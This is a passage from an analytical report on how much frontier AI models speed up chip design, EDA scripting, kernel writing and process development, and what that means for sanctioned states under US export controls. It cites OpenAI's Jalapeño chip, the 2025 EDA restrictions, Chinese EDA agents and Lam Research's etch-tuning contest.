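The team used XLS, an open-source tool that began at Google, for much of the work. An engineer describes a circuit in a language close to ordinary programming languages, and XLS converts the description into Verilog. Infobae's *OpenAI revela cómo diseñó el chip Jalapeño* (2026) explains that this suited language models, which could analyse, change or write parts of the design as code for engineers to check. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a report on OpenAI's conference talk, mentions major changes up to the day the team froze the RTL.

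Agents also took over part of the checking. In a talk quoted in Futurum's *Jalapeño in Nine Months*, Richard Ho, who leads OpenAI's hardware work, said his team starts hundreds of agents that work overnight on verification, timing and area. The agents read the logs, look for the cause of each failure, adjust the settings of the design tools and run them again. This saves engineers much tedious work, but it presumably requires many more simulation servers and software licences than a human team would.

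OpenAI gives figures only for the arithmetic circuits. The models tried different designs for adders and multipliers, and different ways to divide a calculation between pipeline stages, so that circuits could share hardware and store fewer intermediate results. One redesigned multiplier took up about 15% less area and finished in one clock cycle instead of two. OpenAI estimates that such changes reduced logic gate area by about 13% in the vector unit, which handles lists of numbers, and by 10% in the matrix unit. In August, Shan and colleagues had reported a reduction of only 8% for what seems to be the same vector unit.

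Hardwareluxx's *KI optimiert KI-Chips* points out that these savings apply to single blocks, not the whole chip. If the two units together filled half the die, the die would shrink by about 6% and each wafer would yield about 6% more chips. That would help a sanctioned state that is short of wafers, but it wouldn't change its position much. OpenAI instead used the space for more computing power.

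OpenAI has since tried the same approach on circuits from AMD's flagship GPU, and in November 2026 it reported gains of up to 14% in power, performance and area. Its model rewrote the RTL and used Synopsys software to confirm that each new circuit behaved like the old one. OpenAI describes this as roughly a year of progress in less than five months, and says that AMD has already sent a chip with some of the changes for manufacture. AMD's engineers had already optimised these circuits heavily, so this comes closer to a comparison with experts than anything OpenAI has published about Jalapeño's design. But 14% is the best result, and OpenAI doesn't say how many circuits it tried or how many engineers helped.

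OpenAI also compared successive models on two small open-source processors. Each model had to make the processors execute more instructions per second, with about 112,000 tokens per run. GPT-6.2 Astra did best on both, and on one it scored about twice as high as GPT-6 Astra, according to IT之家, although the two models came out only months apart. If the gap is similar in real design work, a recipient would gain a lot from having the newest model instead of one a few months old. But the test was lenient. A design could use up to 16 times the original area without penalty, and OpenAI estimated clock rates without doing a layout.

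### Nine months or sixteen

OpenAI (2026) announced in June that its Jalapeño chip had gone from initial design to tape-out in nine months, which it believes is the fastest development of any advanced high-performance chip designed for one purpose. A summary line in the same announcement wrongly gives the end point as "production", since the company had only engineering samples at the time.

The nine months run from the first RTL code to tape-out, according to ServeTheHome and *'This is how AI should be used'*, Tom's Hardware's interview with Ho. Shan and colleagues count about 16 months because they start from the hiring of the first engineers. The dates below come from these accounts, except for the date of the first RTL code, which is calculated by subtracting nine months from the tape-out date.

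| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | First engineers hired |
| Late 2024 | Architecture concept |
| About February 2025 | First RTL |
| November 2025 | Tape-out |
| May 2026 | First chips return from the foundry |
| End of 2026 | First deployment (planned) |
| 2027 | Volume production, mostly late in the year (planned) |

The two figures are compatible. Sixteen months before the tape-out is July 2024, and nine months before it is February 2025, about when the engineers say they started using models. Infobae gives a third figure of less than 20 months from the initial architecture to the first chip. Counting back from May 2026 puts the start of the architecture work in late 2024.

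Two statements conflict with the other dates, but neither is a good reason to change them. Ho told Tom's Hardware that the work started "back in November 2025", which is the month of the tape-out, so he may have meant 2024. ServeTheHome reported that OpenAI's coding system, Codex, was running on the chip in early 2026, months before the chip existed. The reporter was typing live from the session and may have made a mistake, or the slide may have referred to a simulation.

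A more serious problem is that the nine months may not be comparable with the usual development time. Ho says such a chip used to take 18 months to two years, but he doesn't say where that count starts. Futurum gives the same range and counts from concept to tape-out. On that basis, Jalapeño took up to 14 months, and the saving was 4 to 10 months rather than 9 to 15.

### Models, engineers, Broadcom and TSMC

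OpenAI credits the speed to its models, close collaboration between its hardware and software engineers, and Broadcom's skill in turning designs into chips. It does not say how much each contributed.

The engineers were unusually experienced. Ho previously worked on Google's TPUs, according to The Verge Today's *Openai in house chip development*, which also relays a Reuters report that his team had grown from 20 to 40 people. Infobae reports that the team averaged under 100 people over the project, compared with the usual hundreds, but that figure leaves out the people at Broadcom. Ho's team also chose a simpler chip, which takes less time to design with or without AI. It made what he calls "pragmatic trade-offs", avoiding stacked processor dies and optical links inside the package, both of which are new and difficult.

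Broadcom did most of the physical design and managed the manufacturing. It also supplied networking and connectivity technology it had already developed. Futurum, an advisory firm that works for many technology companies, attributes much of the speed of development to Broadcom's decade of packaging work, including on Google's TPUs. Futurum particularly emphasizes Broadcom's 3D packaging. That emphasis seems misplaced because the chip's designers avoided stacking, but Broadcom's long experience with ordinary CoWoS packaging would still have saved time.

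TSMC contributed a working 3 nm process, the one Nvidia uses for Rubin. OpenAI therefore had a process design kit (PDK) from the start and didn't have to wait for yields on a new process to improve. A design team working with an unfinished process can lose months to PDK changes alone.

AMD's results can be used to estimate how much of the time saved came from the models. A year of progress in five months is a speed-up of 2.4 times. By the formula applied earlier to Verkor's forecast, the models would have to speed up about 86% of the schedule by that factor to halve it. That share seems too high, because Broadcom handled most of the layout and OpenAI used conventional software for the final checks. Some of the saving therefore probably came from the other causes. The estimate is crude, because hundreds of agents working overnight may speed up verification by far more than 2.4 times.

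The dates are another reason for doubt. OpenAI wrote Jalapeño's RTL between about February and November 2025, with models that have since fallen far behind. On the CVDP benchmark, an open-weight model using tools now scores far higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from that period, scored in a single pass. If the 2025 models did halve the schedule, a recipient could probably get much of the same help today from open-weight models, without any agreement. If they didn't, the nine-month schedule is weak evidence that frontier models speed up design.

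However, OpenAI's engineers had internal models, some specialised in chip design, that are not publicly available, according to Infobae. These may have been well ahead of anything on sale in 2025, and a recipient with access to OpenAI's ordinary service would not have had them. That may change, since OpenAI is now working with Synopsys to train a model, GPT-Synopsys, to use chip design software as experts do. Ho has also hinted that OpenAI will offer its design methods to others.

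A sanctioned recipient would lack TSMC's process, could not hire Broadcom to take a design through it, and could not easily obtain the HBM. China already has experienced accelerator designers, so frontier access would add to that resource without supplying the ones it lacks. It is less certain whether a recipient would lack design software. Ho says of the final checks before tape-out that "There’s no real alternative today" to the standard tools from companies such as Synopsys and Cadence, which are both American.

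A state with foundry access could hire Broadcom and order wafers from TSMC, as OpenAI did, but it would have difficulty finding people like Ho. He insists that the models made good engineers more productive and did not replace them, which suggests that a state needs a capable core team before access to frontier models helps much.

It is unclear how small that team could be. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discusses Claude’s Role in Its Custom Chip Engineering* (2026), a brief secondhand report, describes a 15-person team at Anthropic that uses Claude for chip design. Its engineers reportedly expect to finish sooner than Nvidia or AMD would, but they based this on estimates of their own work and of how those companies work, without timing any equivalent projects. Anthropic has not announced a chip, and NDTV reported that it gave no timeline when it confirmed in August that it was building the team.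 One of its recruits is Clive Chan, OpenAI's second hardware hire and a key engineer on Jalapeño, so even this small team has experience that is hard to find.

### Kernels for a new chip

The evidence on software is stronger. A new accelerator has no kernels, and OpenAI gave its models most of the work of writing them after the first chips came back from fabrication in May 2026.

The process starts with a kernel that gives correct results but runs slowly. An AI system then searches for better ways to divide the work among the chip's cores, place the data in memory and overlap one step with the next. It measures each version and uses the results to guide the next one. In one case reported by Infobae, an attention kernel went from 0.31% of the chip's theoretical limit to 88.94% in about 40 hours. That is an improvement of almost 290 times, but the first version was so slow that any engineer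 would soon have improved it.

Kernels written by human experts are a fairer baseline. The AI-written kernels ran 1.5 to 1.8 times faster than the experts' versions on two selected parts of GPT-OSS, an open-weight OpenAI model: attention and the mixture-of-experts layers, where each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks. OpenAI notes that these gains do not apply to the whole model. For example, if the selected parts took up 60% of the running time, the whole model would run about 1.25 to 1.36 times faster. OpenAI doesn't say how long the experts had worked on their versions, and a first attempt would be much easier to beat than a polished one.

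OpenAI also got three open-weight models running at high performance on the chip within two months, although it had not originally planned to run any of them there. One was DeepSeek R1, which uses its own form of attention. Shan and colleagues write that OpenAI had no kernels for it until the benchmark tests, and that Codex wrote them without help from the kernel engineers. Throughput more than doubled at some settings in less than two weeks. Some of the kernels are about 3,000 lines long, and OpenAI checks them for correctness. Engineers had worked more closely on the early kernels, before the company scaled up its internal version of Codex.

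The models worked under favourable conditions. OpenAI designed the chip to behave predictably so that an AI system could program it, and had a simulator that predicted its speed to within 5% of the measured value. The engineers who had designed the hardware were also available to help. Models may do less well on accelerators that were not designed for AI systems to program, so writing kernels for Huawei's chips is a useful test.

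Kernels are nevertheless the part of the Jalapeño project that a sanctioned state could copy most easily. Better kernels get more work out of accelerators the state already has and require no foundry. OpenAI also used something close to its newest models for this work, Codex with GPT-Astra, on the kernels for the three open-weight models, whereas models from 2025 had helped to write the RTL. Frontier access might therefore matter more for software than for circuit design, although OpenAI has not published a comparison with kernels written by open-weight models.

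### Nine months out of 31

Even if models did halve the design time, a recipient would not get its accelerators in half the time. Let D₀ be the old design time, D₁ the new one and T the time from tape-out to deployment. The share of the schedule that the recipient saves is

(D₀ − D₁) ÷ (D₀ + T)

For Jalapeño, T is about 13 months, from November 2025 to the planned deployment at the end of 2026. If design time falls from 18 months to 9, the total falls from 31 months to 22, or by 29%. The table shows how much this saving depends on the baseline and on what counts as the finish.

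| Design time | Counted until | Old total | New total | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 9 months | First deployment | 31 months | 22 months | 29% |
| 24 to 9 months | First deployment | 37 months | 22 months | 41% |
| 18 to 14 months | First deployment | 31 months | 27 months | 13% |
| 18 to 9 months | Volume production, end of 2027 | 43 months | 34 months | 21% |

The third row uses the time from concept to tape-out, which probably matches the 18-month baseline better. The second row is the most favourable to OpenAI because it uses the longest estimate of the old design time and the shortest estimate of the new one.

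Manufacturing and packaging the first chips took about six of the 13 months after tape-out. That matches the six months assumed earlier for a state with foundry access, but it produces only a handful of chips for the lab. OpenAI allowed another seven months for testing, software and preparation for use in data centres. Models could speed up some of this work. If they halved the seven months as well, the total would fall to 18.5 months, 40% less than the original 31.

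Part of that time goes on a second round of manufacturing, which a model can't speed up. A revised version of Jalapeño was already in the foundry in August, with about 25% better performance per watt than the first. Tom's Hardware suggests that such a large gain may point to oversights in the original design, and adds that outsiders can't tell whether people or models made any such oversights. If rushing caused them, fixing them used up some of the time saved before tape-out.

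The first deployment will also be small. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* reports that OpenAI expects a limited number of systems in 2026 and more in 2027. Shan and colleagues say the next goal after first production is 100 megawatts. They put the power draw of a rack with 128 chips and its host computers at about 160 kilowatts, so that would be enough for around 80,000 accelerators, before allowing for cooling. OpenAI wants its own chips to account for 10 gigawatts by 2029, according to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026). That is a hundred times the 100-megawatt goal, and by then foundry capacity and memory supply will matter far more than whether the first design took 9 months or 18.

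A recipient would not save nine months on every generation either. Ho doubts that OpenAI will repeat such a fast schedule on consecutive chips, because manufacturing and memory technology will not improve quickly enough to justify it. He sees no point in replacing a fleet of accelerators for a 2% gain. A state that starts with poor chips has more room to improve, so it might find rapid redesigns worthwhile for longer, provided it could get them manufactured.

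OpenAI still depends on other companies for chips. Jalapeño is not designed for training, so OpenAI will keep buying from Nvidia and AMD. Jalapeño also needs TSMC's wafers and packaging, and Futurum expects that competition with Google and Meta for the same packaging lines could limit deployment more than design did. A recipient state would face the same competition, probably with a smaller order.

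## The 2025 cut-off of chip design software and China's AI design tools

OpenAI's chip team still relied on standard design software for its final checks before tape-out. Chinese chip designers mostly use the same products, and for five weeks in 2025 the US government restricted their sale to China. AI could help a sanctioned state cope with such a cut-off by writing scripts to run the tools it already has, improving the algorithms inside them, or helping programmers replace them. Chinese models already write these scripts well enough that frontier access would probably add little. A frontier model might make more difference in replacing the tools, which is much harder.

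### The restrictions of May 2025

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, imposed the restrictions by letter. Synopsys (2025) received its letter on 29 May and suspended its financial forecasts. insideHPC's *White House Imposing Export Restrictions on EDA Software to China* (2025) lists Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, a German company with a US design software unit.

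It was unclear exactly what the companies could still sell. A Commerce Department source said the department had in some cases suspended existing export licences or added new licence requirements (Trend, *Američania sťažujú Číne vývoj AI čipov, stopli export špeciálneho softvéru*). Synopsys reportedly told its staff in China to halt all sales and services (Tom's Hardware, *Chip design software giant pauses China sales and suspends financial guidance*).

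Morgan Stanley, a bank, estimated that the three companies took 82% of the revenue in China's EDA market in 2024, according to a *South China Morning Post* report reproduced on SemiWiki, an industry website. Revenue share is only a rough guide to dependence, because lacking even one inexpensive tool can hold up a whole project. The suppliers also depended on China, which accounted for about 16% of Synopsys's revenue and 12% of Cadence's, according to Jacobs in *US lifts chip design software export ban to China*.

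On 2 July, 34 days after its first letter, BIS sent Synopsys another letter withdrawing the restrictions with immediate effect. Hawkins reports in *US lifts chip design software curbs on China in trade deal* that Siemens had restored full access for its Chinese customers, while Synopsys and Cadence were still resuming service. Washington had imposed the curbs in response to Chinese limits on rare earth exports. It lifted them under a trade agreement in which Beijing promised to approve critical mineral exports faster.

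This is a direct example of compute leverage, since the United States used access to design tools to get something it wanted. According to Hawkins, some officials were relieved to give up what they saw as a lower-priority control and keep the limits on Nvidia's chips, while others thought the software was too important to negotiate away.

The episode is weak evidence of how long Chinese designers could have managed alone. Companies usually buy EDA licences for a fixed term, often several years, so most engineers could probably have kept using the software they had, without updates or support. A longer cut-off would have hurt more, but even a short one gives customers a reason to pay for a domestic alternative.

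The next major rule, in November 2026, focused on other steps. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes new controls on remote computing power and tighter ones on foundries and packaging companies. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that a foundry needs a licence to transfer certain advanced chips unless the designer has approved or authorised status. Foundries must also presume that the controls cover chips made at 16/14 nm or finer. TSMC has paused several shipments while it reviews them, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*.

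A Chinese company that can't use a foreign foundry has to turn to a domestic one such as SMIC, and needs design software that works with that foundry's process.

### What an EDA suite contains

An EDA suite is a set of separate programs that pass files to one another. It includes RTL simulators and the synthesis and place-and-route software that produces a layout. It also includes circuit simulators and the layout editors that analog and memory designers use to draw much of the circuit themselves.

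The last group of programs checks the finished layout, a stage engineers call sign-off. An extraction tool calculates the electrical resistance and capacitance of every wire, and a timing tool uses those values to check whether each signal arrives on time. A design-rule checker finds shapes that the factory can't print reliably, such as two wires too close together. Another program compares the layout with the intended circuit.

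Language models are much better suited to writing specifications, RTL and scripts than to layout. Youngman and colleagues point out that the first three are text, whereas a layout is geometry, which is hard to represent as a sequence of words. Conventional software still does the geometry, and they find that language models help with layout mainly by writing scripts and reading logs and timing reports.

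### Why the final checks need the foundry

A design-rule checker needs a rule file for the specific manufacturing process. The foundry writes this file after many experiments and test wafers, and an advanced process can need thousands of rules. The timing and extraction tools also need models of how the foundry's transistors and wires behave. The rule file and models are part of the process design kit (PDK), which foundries keep confidential because it would help a competitor copy the process.

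The foundry then has to check that a tool uses the information correctly, by running it on test designs and comparing its output with trusted results or with measurements of real chips. If they agree closely enough, the foundry certifies the tool for that process. A designer who uses an uncertified tool and gets faulty chips back can't easily tell whether the design, the tool or the factory caused the faults.

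An inaccurate tool also costs performance. Suppose real signal delays may be longer than the tool's estimates by a fraction e. The designer then has to reduce the clock rate from f to

f ÷ (1 + e)

If e is 5%, the clock must run 4.8% slower, and if e is 2%, it must run 2% slower. A state short of wafers might accept losing a few per cent of clock speed, but not a missed design-rule violation that ruins every chip on the wafer.

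Zang and colleagues argue that agents can work safely in this setting because they only propose changes, while conventional tools perform the final checks. They also note that industrial data, such as the logs from a 5 nm tape-out, stays inside companies. A frontier model therefore won't have learned much of it from the public web, so access to the model would not give a recipient that data.

This is only a partial obstacle for China, because SMIC owns the data for its own process and can share it with a Chinese toolmaker, whatever the US government decides. The two companies would still have to do the measurements and testing, which takes engineers, wafers and time.

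### Agents that write scripts

Engineers run most EDA tools through scripts, because a design involves too many operations to do by hand. A script might draw a set of shapes, run the router with new settings or collect timing results. The commands are often poorly documented, and a wrong one may fail without an error message, so even a model that programs well can struggle with them.

*Self-Evolving Beyond Human-Crafted Experience for EDA Scripting* (Liu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports the most useful test for assessing China's position. The team tested an agent on 158 tasks in PyAether, the Python interface to a layout platform from the Chinese company Empyrean. The researchers are mainly from Tsinghua University and CXMT, a Chinese maker of DRAM, the type of memory in HBM stacks.

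Each task describes a function for the agent to write. The agent searches the tool's documentation, writes the code, runs it in an isolated copy of the software and revises it if something goes wrong. Before the agent submits its answer, a separate program checks it for four kinds of mistake, including invented commands. A hidden test then determines whether the result is correct.

In one task, the agent had to join two crossing wires on different layers with a via, a vertical connection. It first searched the documentation in ordinary language, failed to find the data types it needed, and passed the tool a Python list where the tool required a special object. When it could also search by keyword, it found the right definitions and completed the task.

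Scores rise most when the model can run the code. *ZhuLong* (2026), which introduced an earlier version of the agent, reports a score of 32.3% when the model could only look up documentation and 78.5% for the full system. Feedback from running the code accounted for 43 percentage points. Liu and colleagues then improved the software around the model and compared the old and new versions on five models.

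| Model | Earlier agent | Newer agent |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Preview | 81.0% | 92.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 74.7% | 91.1% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 83.5% | 89.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Preview | 78.5% | 85.4% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-pro | 55.7% | 71.5% |

Without a better model, the program that looks for mistakes added 6.3 points to DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score, better search added 1.3, and written advice from a senior engineer added 3.8.

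Liu and colleagues tested five models, all from Chinese companies. The best system failed only 12 of the 158 tasks, so an American frontier model could solve at most 12 more. If engineers spend 10% of their time on scripts like these, and the agent saves all the time on every task it solves, the best Chinese system would save 9.2% of their time and a perfect one would save 10%.

The real difference could be larger because the tasks are short functions. Writing a script that manages a whole layout over several days is harder, and frontier models may do better at it. Each score in the table also comes from a single run. Some errors would be easy to miss, since 54.1% of the 111 failures across the five models came from programs that ran but produced a wrong result.

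Liu and colleagues also tried replacing the engineer's advice with notes that the agent wrote from its own past attempts. On 40 harder tasks, the notes raised the average score from 66.0% to 80.0%, while the engineer's advice raised it to 77.5%. The difference is one task in 40, smaller than the variation between runs, so the two methods did about equally well. Another round of notes made the results worse, and the team discarded it. A Chinese chipmaker can apparently adapt an agent to a domestic tool with a domestic model and little expert help.

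An agent can improve a chip as well as save labour if it uses the results of one stage to change an earlier one. Youngman and colleagues cite gains of 15–30% in timing and 10–20% in area from a system that fed layout results back to an earlier stage. They don't describe the baseline. If it was the tools' default settings, a good engineer would have found some of the same improvements.

### Better algorithms inside the tools

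Some AI systems replace part of the calculation inside an EDA tool. AlphaChip, which Google researchers developed, places large blocks on a chip using a neural network that learns by trial and error. Zang and colleagues write that such systems have already contributed to industrial chips that reached tape-out. Other networks estimate the result of a slow calculation so designers can discard weak options early. Youngman and colleagues cite one that predicts power use to within 2% and runs more than six times faster than the usual method.

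These networks learn from circuits and layouts and don't need a general language model to run. Training data is the scarce input, since each example may require a full run of the design software. Youngman and colleagues say this data is orders of magnitude scarcer than ordinary training text. A large Chinese chip designer could produce it from its own projects, while a frontier model would supply only advice and code.

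A language model could also rewrite the algorithm itself. This is difficult but fairly ordinary software engineering, and progress is easy to measure by comparing run time, wire length or chip area before and after each change. Anyone can start from open-source synthesis and layout tools. Frontier access could matter more here than for short scripts, because the work takes longer and involves much larger programs. But even with a better placement algorithm, the state would still depend on someone else's sign-off tools.

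### QiMeng's two processors

The Chinese Academy of Sciences announced QiMeng, an automated chip design system, while the 2025 restrictions were in force. SemiWiki's copy of the *South China Morning Post* report describes three layers: a large language model specialised in processors at the bottom, an agent that designs hardware and software in the middle, and applications such as writing circuit code or tuning an operating system at the top.

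The researchers who developed QiMeng-CPU-v1 and QiMeng-CPU-v2 compare the first with Intel's 486, which went on sale in 1989, and the second with Arm's Cortex-A53, a small core common in phones of the 2010s. Both QiMeng processors are general-purpose and much simpler than a modern accelerator.

A foundry manufactured the first processor, and in a 2023 paper Academy researchers described the chip running Linux. They had generated its logic with a method that learns from examples of inputs and correct outputs, without using a language model. The chip is therefore evidence of automated design, but not of what a language model can do. It is unclear whether anyone has manufactured the second processor.

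The QiMeng team also claims that the system could design a custom chip for self-driving cars in days instead of weeks. The full design of an advanced chip takes a year or more, so a design that people finish in weeks must be for a much smaller chip or cover only part of the work.

QiMeng doesn't seem to depend on American frontier models. One of its components, CodeV-R1, which writes Verilog, is a fine-tuned version of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen. QiMeng's developers hope to automate the whole process of design and verification, but it doesn't replace the software that Washington restricted. Its designs still need tools to lay them out and check them against a foundry's rules.

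### Empyrean's four weeks to one

Empyrean is the Chinese company most likely to supply those tools. Cao, writing in the *South China Morning Post* in 2023, called it one of China's best hopes of relying less on imported design software. The head of the agency that supervises China's state-owned companies had just visited Empyrean and asked for more progress. Empyrean had begun to develop AI-based design automation by January 2023, according to Lu's *Chinese EDA leader revealed plans to develop chiplet and AI-based design automation*.

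In 2026, Empyrean's chairman, Liu Weiping, said at a trade show in Shanghai that AI agents had cut a four-week process to one week. Dir.bg's *Китай вкара ИИ агенти в проектирането на чипове* describes the process as optimising a design and simulating how the chip will behave. Engineers set the task, and the agents coordinate the tools, analyse the results and suggest improvements. Dir.bg's headline extends this to a fourfold speed-up of chip development as a whole, whereas PurePC's *Chiński gigant EDA stawia na agentową AI* (2026) applies the figure to one design task.

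The claim comes from the head of a company that sells the software, and no published test supports it. It is unclear which chip Liu had in mind, how many engineers worked on it, whether the four weeks were a measured time or a typical one, and which model the agents use. The model is probably Chinese, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in China.

Even if the figure is right, the time saved on a whole project depends on how often such work comes up. If the task occurs once in a 24-month design, agents save three weeks, or about 3%. If similar work fills a quarter of the schedule and all of it becomes four times faster, the project takes 19% less time. That would be a useful gain, and China seems to be getting it without frontier access.

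### Replacing the suite

To replace the whole suite, a state needs a working version of every essential program, tests showing that the programs give correct answers, and a foundry willing to certify them. Frontier models could write much of the code. Their lead may be larger in writing design software than in scripting, as it was on the hidden circuits of *ChiProgramBench*, but no one appears to have published a similar comparison for this work.

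Testing would probably take longer than writing the code. Developers of a new timing tool need correct answers to check its results against, either from an established tool or from measurements of manufactured chips. As long as Chinese companies can buy Western tools, they can run a Western tool and their own on the same design and investigate each difference. After a cut-off, they would have to rely more on measurements, which are available only after the foundry finishes a batch of wafers.

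American suppliers may reduce a recipient's incentive to build a replacement for their design software. GPT-Synopsys, the model that OpenAI and Synopsys are training to use design software, will run on OpenAI's servers. Synopsys plans to sell the computing power, the model and the software licences as one package. A recipient with access to this service might design chips faster, but it would depend more on American tools. If the supplier withdrew the service, the recipient would lose the software licences along with the model.

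Synopsys's chief product management officer, Ravi Subramanian, said in October 2026 that the company was exploring partnerships with Chinese AI laboratories to build similar tools for China, as IT之家's *新思科技拟寻求与中国 AI 实验室合作，在华加速芯片设计* relays from Nikkei Asia. He said this before the November rule, and the plans may have changed since. Such a tool would give Chinese designers an AI version of Synopsys's software without any American frontier model. Another cut-off like the one in 2025 could still cut Chinese designers off from the software, but the Chinese model would keep working, and its developers could adapt it to Empyrean's tools.

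## Lam Research's contest between engineers and algorithms in process development

A sanctioned state that can design a chip and check its layout still has to manufacture it, and its own engineers have to develop the process. They choose settings for hundreds of steps, try them on wafers, measure the results and adjust. AI that reduced the number of trials could bring a process into production sooner and raise its yield. A state with access to a foundry gains little from such AI, since the foundry has already developed its process.

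In the clearest experiment on the question, Lam Research, an American company that makes chipmaking machines, had process engineers compete against algorithms. The experiment did not involve language models. *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (Kanarik, Osowiecki et al., 2023) reports that the algorithms alone nearly always lost to the best engineer, but that the two together halved the cost.

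### Etching a deep hole

Lam's test case was a plasma etch that cuts a deep, narrow hole into a layer of silicon dioxide. The machine uses radio-frequency power to turn gas into a plasma, a mixture of ions, electrons and reactive molecules, which removes the oxide wherever a patterned mask leaves it exposed. Some of the gases also leave a Teflon-like coating that protects the mask and the walls of the hole. The etch stops if there is too much coating, and the hole widens if there is too little.

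An engineer controls 11 settings, which together make up a recipe: the pressure, two power levels, five gas flows, two settings for pulsing the power, and the wafer's temperature. A successful recipe has to meet six targets at once, and a change that fixes the hole's depth can spoil its width. *Few-Shot Test-Time Optimization Without Retraining for Semiconductor Recipe Generation and Beyond* (Gu, Ying and colleagues, 2025) lists the targets. The hole must be 2,250–2,750 nm deep and 190–210 nm wide, both at the top and at its widest point. The widths at the top and bottom may differ by at most 15 nm. The etch must advance by more than 100 nm a minute, and more than 350 nm of the mask must survive.

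A real trial uses a wafer, machine time and an electron microscope, which together cost more than $1,000. Engineers therefore test only about a hundred of the trillions of possible recipes. Semiconductor Engineering calls this "the little data problem". With so few results, a machine-learning model tends to memorise them instead of learning a pattern that holds for new recipes.

### The contest

Lam ran the contest on a simulator, because variation between real wafers and machines would have made the results hard to interpret. The simulator's developers calibrated it with existing data and adjusted it until it reproduced the general behaviour of real etches. A player submitted a batch of one or more recipes and received the six measurements and a picture of the hole. The score was the cost of reaching the target, in dollars:

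C = 1,000 × (r + b)

Here r is the number of recipes and b the number of batches. A random recipe had about a 0.003% chance of meeting the target.

Six process engineers with doctorates took part, three with more than seven years' experience and three with less than one. Three people with no relevant experience also took part. The engineers used their knowledge of plasmas, tried four recipes at a time on average and nearly always changed only one or two settings at once. They improved quickly at first, then slowly as they struggled to meet all six targets together. Senior engineers spent about half as much as junior ones for the same progress, and the best senior engineer reached the target for $105,000. Gu and colleagues put this at 84 trials, which fits the cost formula, since 84 recipes in 21 batches of four cost $105,000.

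The computer players were three versions of Bayesian optimisation. Each fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to predict the outcome of each untried recipe, with a margin of error. It then picks a recipe that looks promising or would reduce the uncertainty, and updates the model with the result. All three versions began with 32 random recipes and no knowledge of etching, then tried one recipe at a time. Lam ran each version 100 times and stopped any run that reached the best engineer's cost. Only 13 of the 300 runs beat the engineer. Lam let one run continue past that cost, and it met the target at $739,000.

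Next, Lam had the best engineer start the job and an algorithm finish it. The algorithm received the engineer's results up to one of five handover points, A to E, along with a narrower range for each setting. The engineer made no decisions after the handover. The table gives the share of runs that cost less than $105,000.

| Statistical model | Algorithm alone | Handover at point A |
|---|---|---|
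| Linear model | under 1% | 20% |
| Tree-structured Parzen estimator | 2% | 43% |
| Gaussian process | 11% | 42% |

Point A was too early, since the algorithms still lost more often than they won. All three algorithms did best at point C, where the Gaussian process version had a median cost of $52,000. After point C the total cost rose again, because the engineer's extra trials added expense but no longer helped the algorithm much.

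Kanarik and colleagues attribute the pattern to the engineers' knowledge. The engineers knew roughly what each setting does, so they could ignore most of the possible recipes, while the algorithms wasted early trials on recipes the engineers would have ruled out. Near the target, the settings interact in complicated ways, so changing one or two at a time is slow, but an algorithm can change all 11 together.

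Part of the algorithms' improvement came simply from searching within the engineer's narrower ranges, where a random recipe had a 0.27% chance of success, 90 times higher than before. The pricing counted against the algorithms, because a recipe tried alone cost $2,000, while one in a batch of four cost $1,250. Lam found the best handover point only by trying all five, which a real fab (a chip factory) could not afford to do for each new step.

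The money saved on one step is small. If a leading-edge process has 1,500 steps, half of them use plasma, and $53,000 is saved on each plasma step, the total is about $40 million. That is less than half a per cent of the nearly $10 billion that TechInsights estimates for research on one node. A sanctioned state would probably care more about the time saved.

### Language models as a substitute for the expert's start

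Kanarik and colleagues expected that algorithms could take over earlier if someone built an engineer's knowledge into them. Language models train on textbooks and papers about these processes, so they might supply some of that knowledge. Two preprints from 2026 provide some evidence of how well this works, though both rely on simulation.

In *Performance of AI agents based on reasoning language models*, Yanguas-Gil (2026) had agents built on OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 tune atomic layer deposition, which builds up a film by exposing the wafer to two gases in turn. Each cycle adds a fixed thickness once the doses are long enough, and the agent had to find the shortest doses that achieve this. It usually needed about 10 to 15 trials, similar to published work by human experts, and the median result was 2% below full growth. In one set of runs, a hint such as the expected thickness per cycle reduced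 the average from 21 trials to about 14, which supports the idea that prior knowledge saves trials.

But this task has two settings instead of 11, and the results still varied a lot between runs. When both gases reacted slowly and the first guess was far too short, GPT-5's recipes fell an average of 14% short of full growth. The o3 agent also struggled to recognise a faulty process in which the film keeps getting thicker as the dose gets longer. In three tests with different severities, it noticed the fault in 3, 6 and 5 out of 10 runs. It missed the fault mainly because it often stopped before trying long doses. Yanguas-Gil sees no significant advantage over ordinary algorithms when the job is only automated tuning of this kind.

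*VPEvolve*, the other preprint (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026), applies an AI agent to lithography. Optical effects distort the printed pattern, so engineers alter the mask to compensate. Their software follows a recipe that can run to tens of thousands of lines, most of them rules for particular shapes. The agent read manuals, edited the recipe and tested each version in Calibre, a commercial tool from Siemens, with ten trials for each of 20 small layouts. On the layer that contains the transistor gates, it reduced the worst edge-position error from 18.3 nm to 5.4 nm on average, while Bayesian optimisation reduced it only to 17.9 nm. On the first metal layer, the agent reduced the error from 22.1 nm to 15.7 nm, and Bayesian optimisation reduced it to 21.8 nm.

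Most of this improvement did not depend on learning from a series of trials. A version that was given only the current recipe and the latest result reached 8.1 nm on the gate layer, about four-fifths of the full improvement. The manuals, layout tools and written guidance that the team supplied seem to have produced much of the gain, as the engineer's first trials did in Lam's contest.

Li and colleagues got these results with Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model. They also tried six others, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Luna. Of those six, two open-weight models had the smallest worst-case errors, Gemma on the gate layer and DeepSeek on the metal layer. The comparison disadvantaged Claude and GPT, because the team switched off their reasoning and neither was its developer's strongest model. Even so, a Chinese fab would have little reason to wait for frontier access before trying this.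 It would have to repeat the work on its own process, though, since the test layouts come from an academic 45 nm kit, several generations behind the processes used to make accelerators.

### Finding out why chips fail

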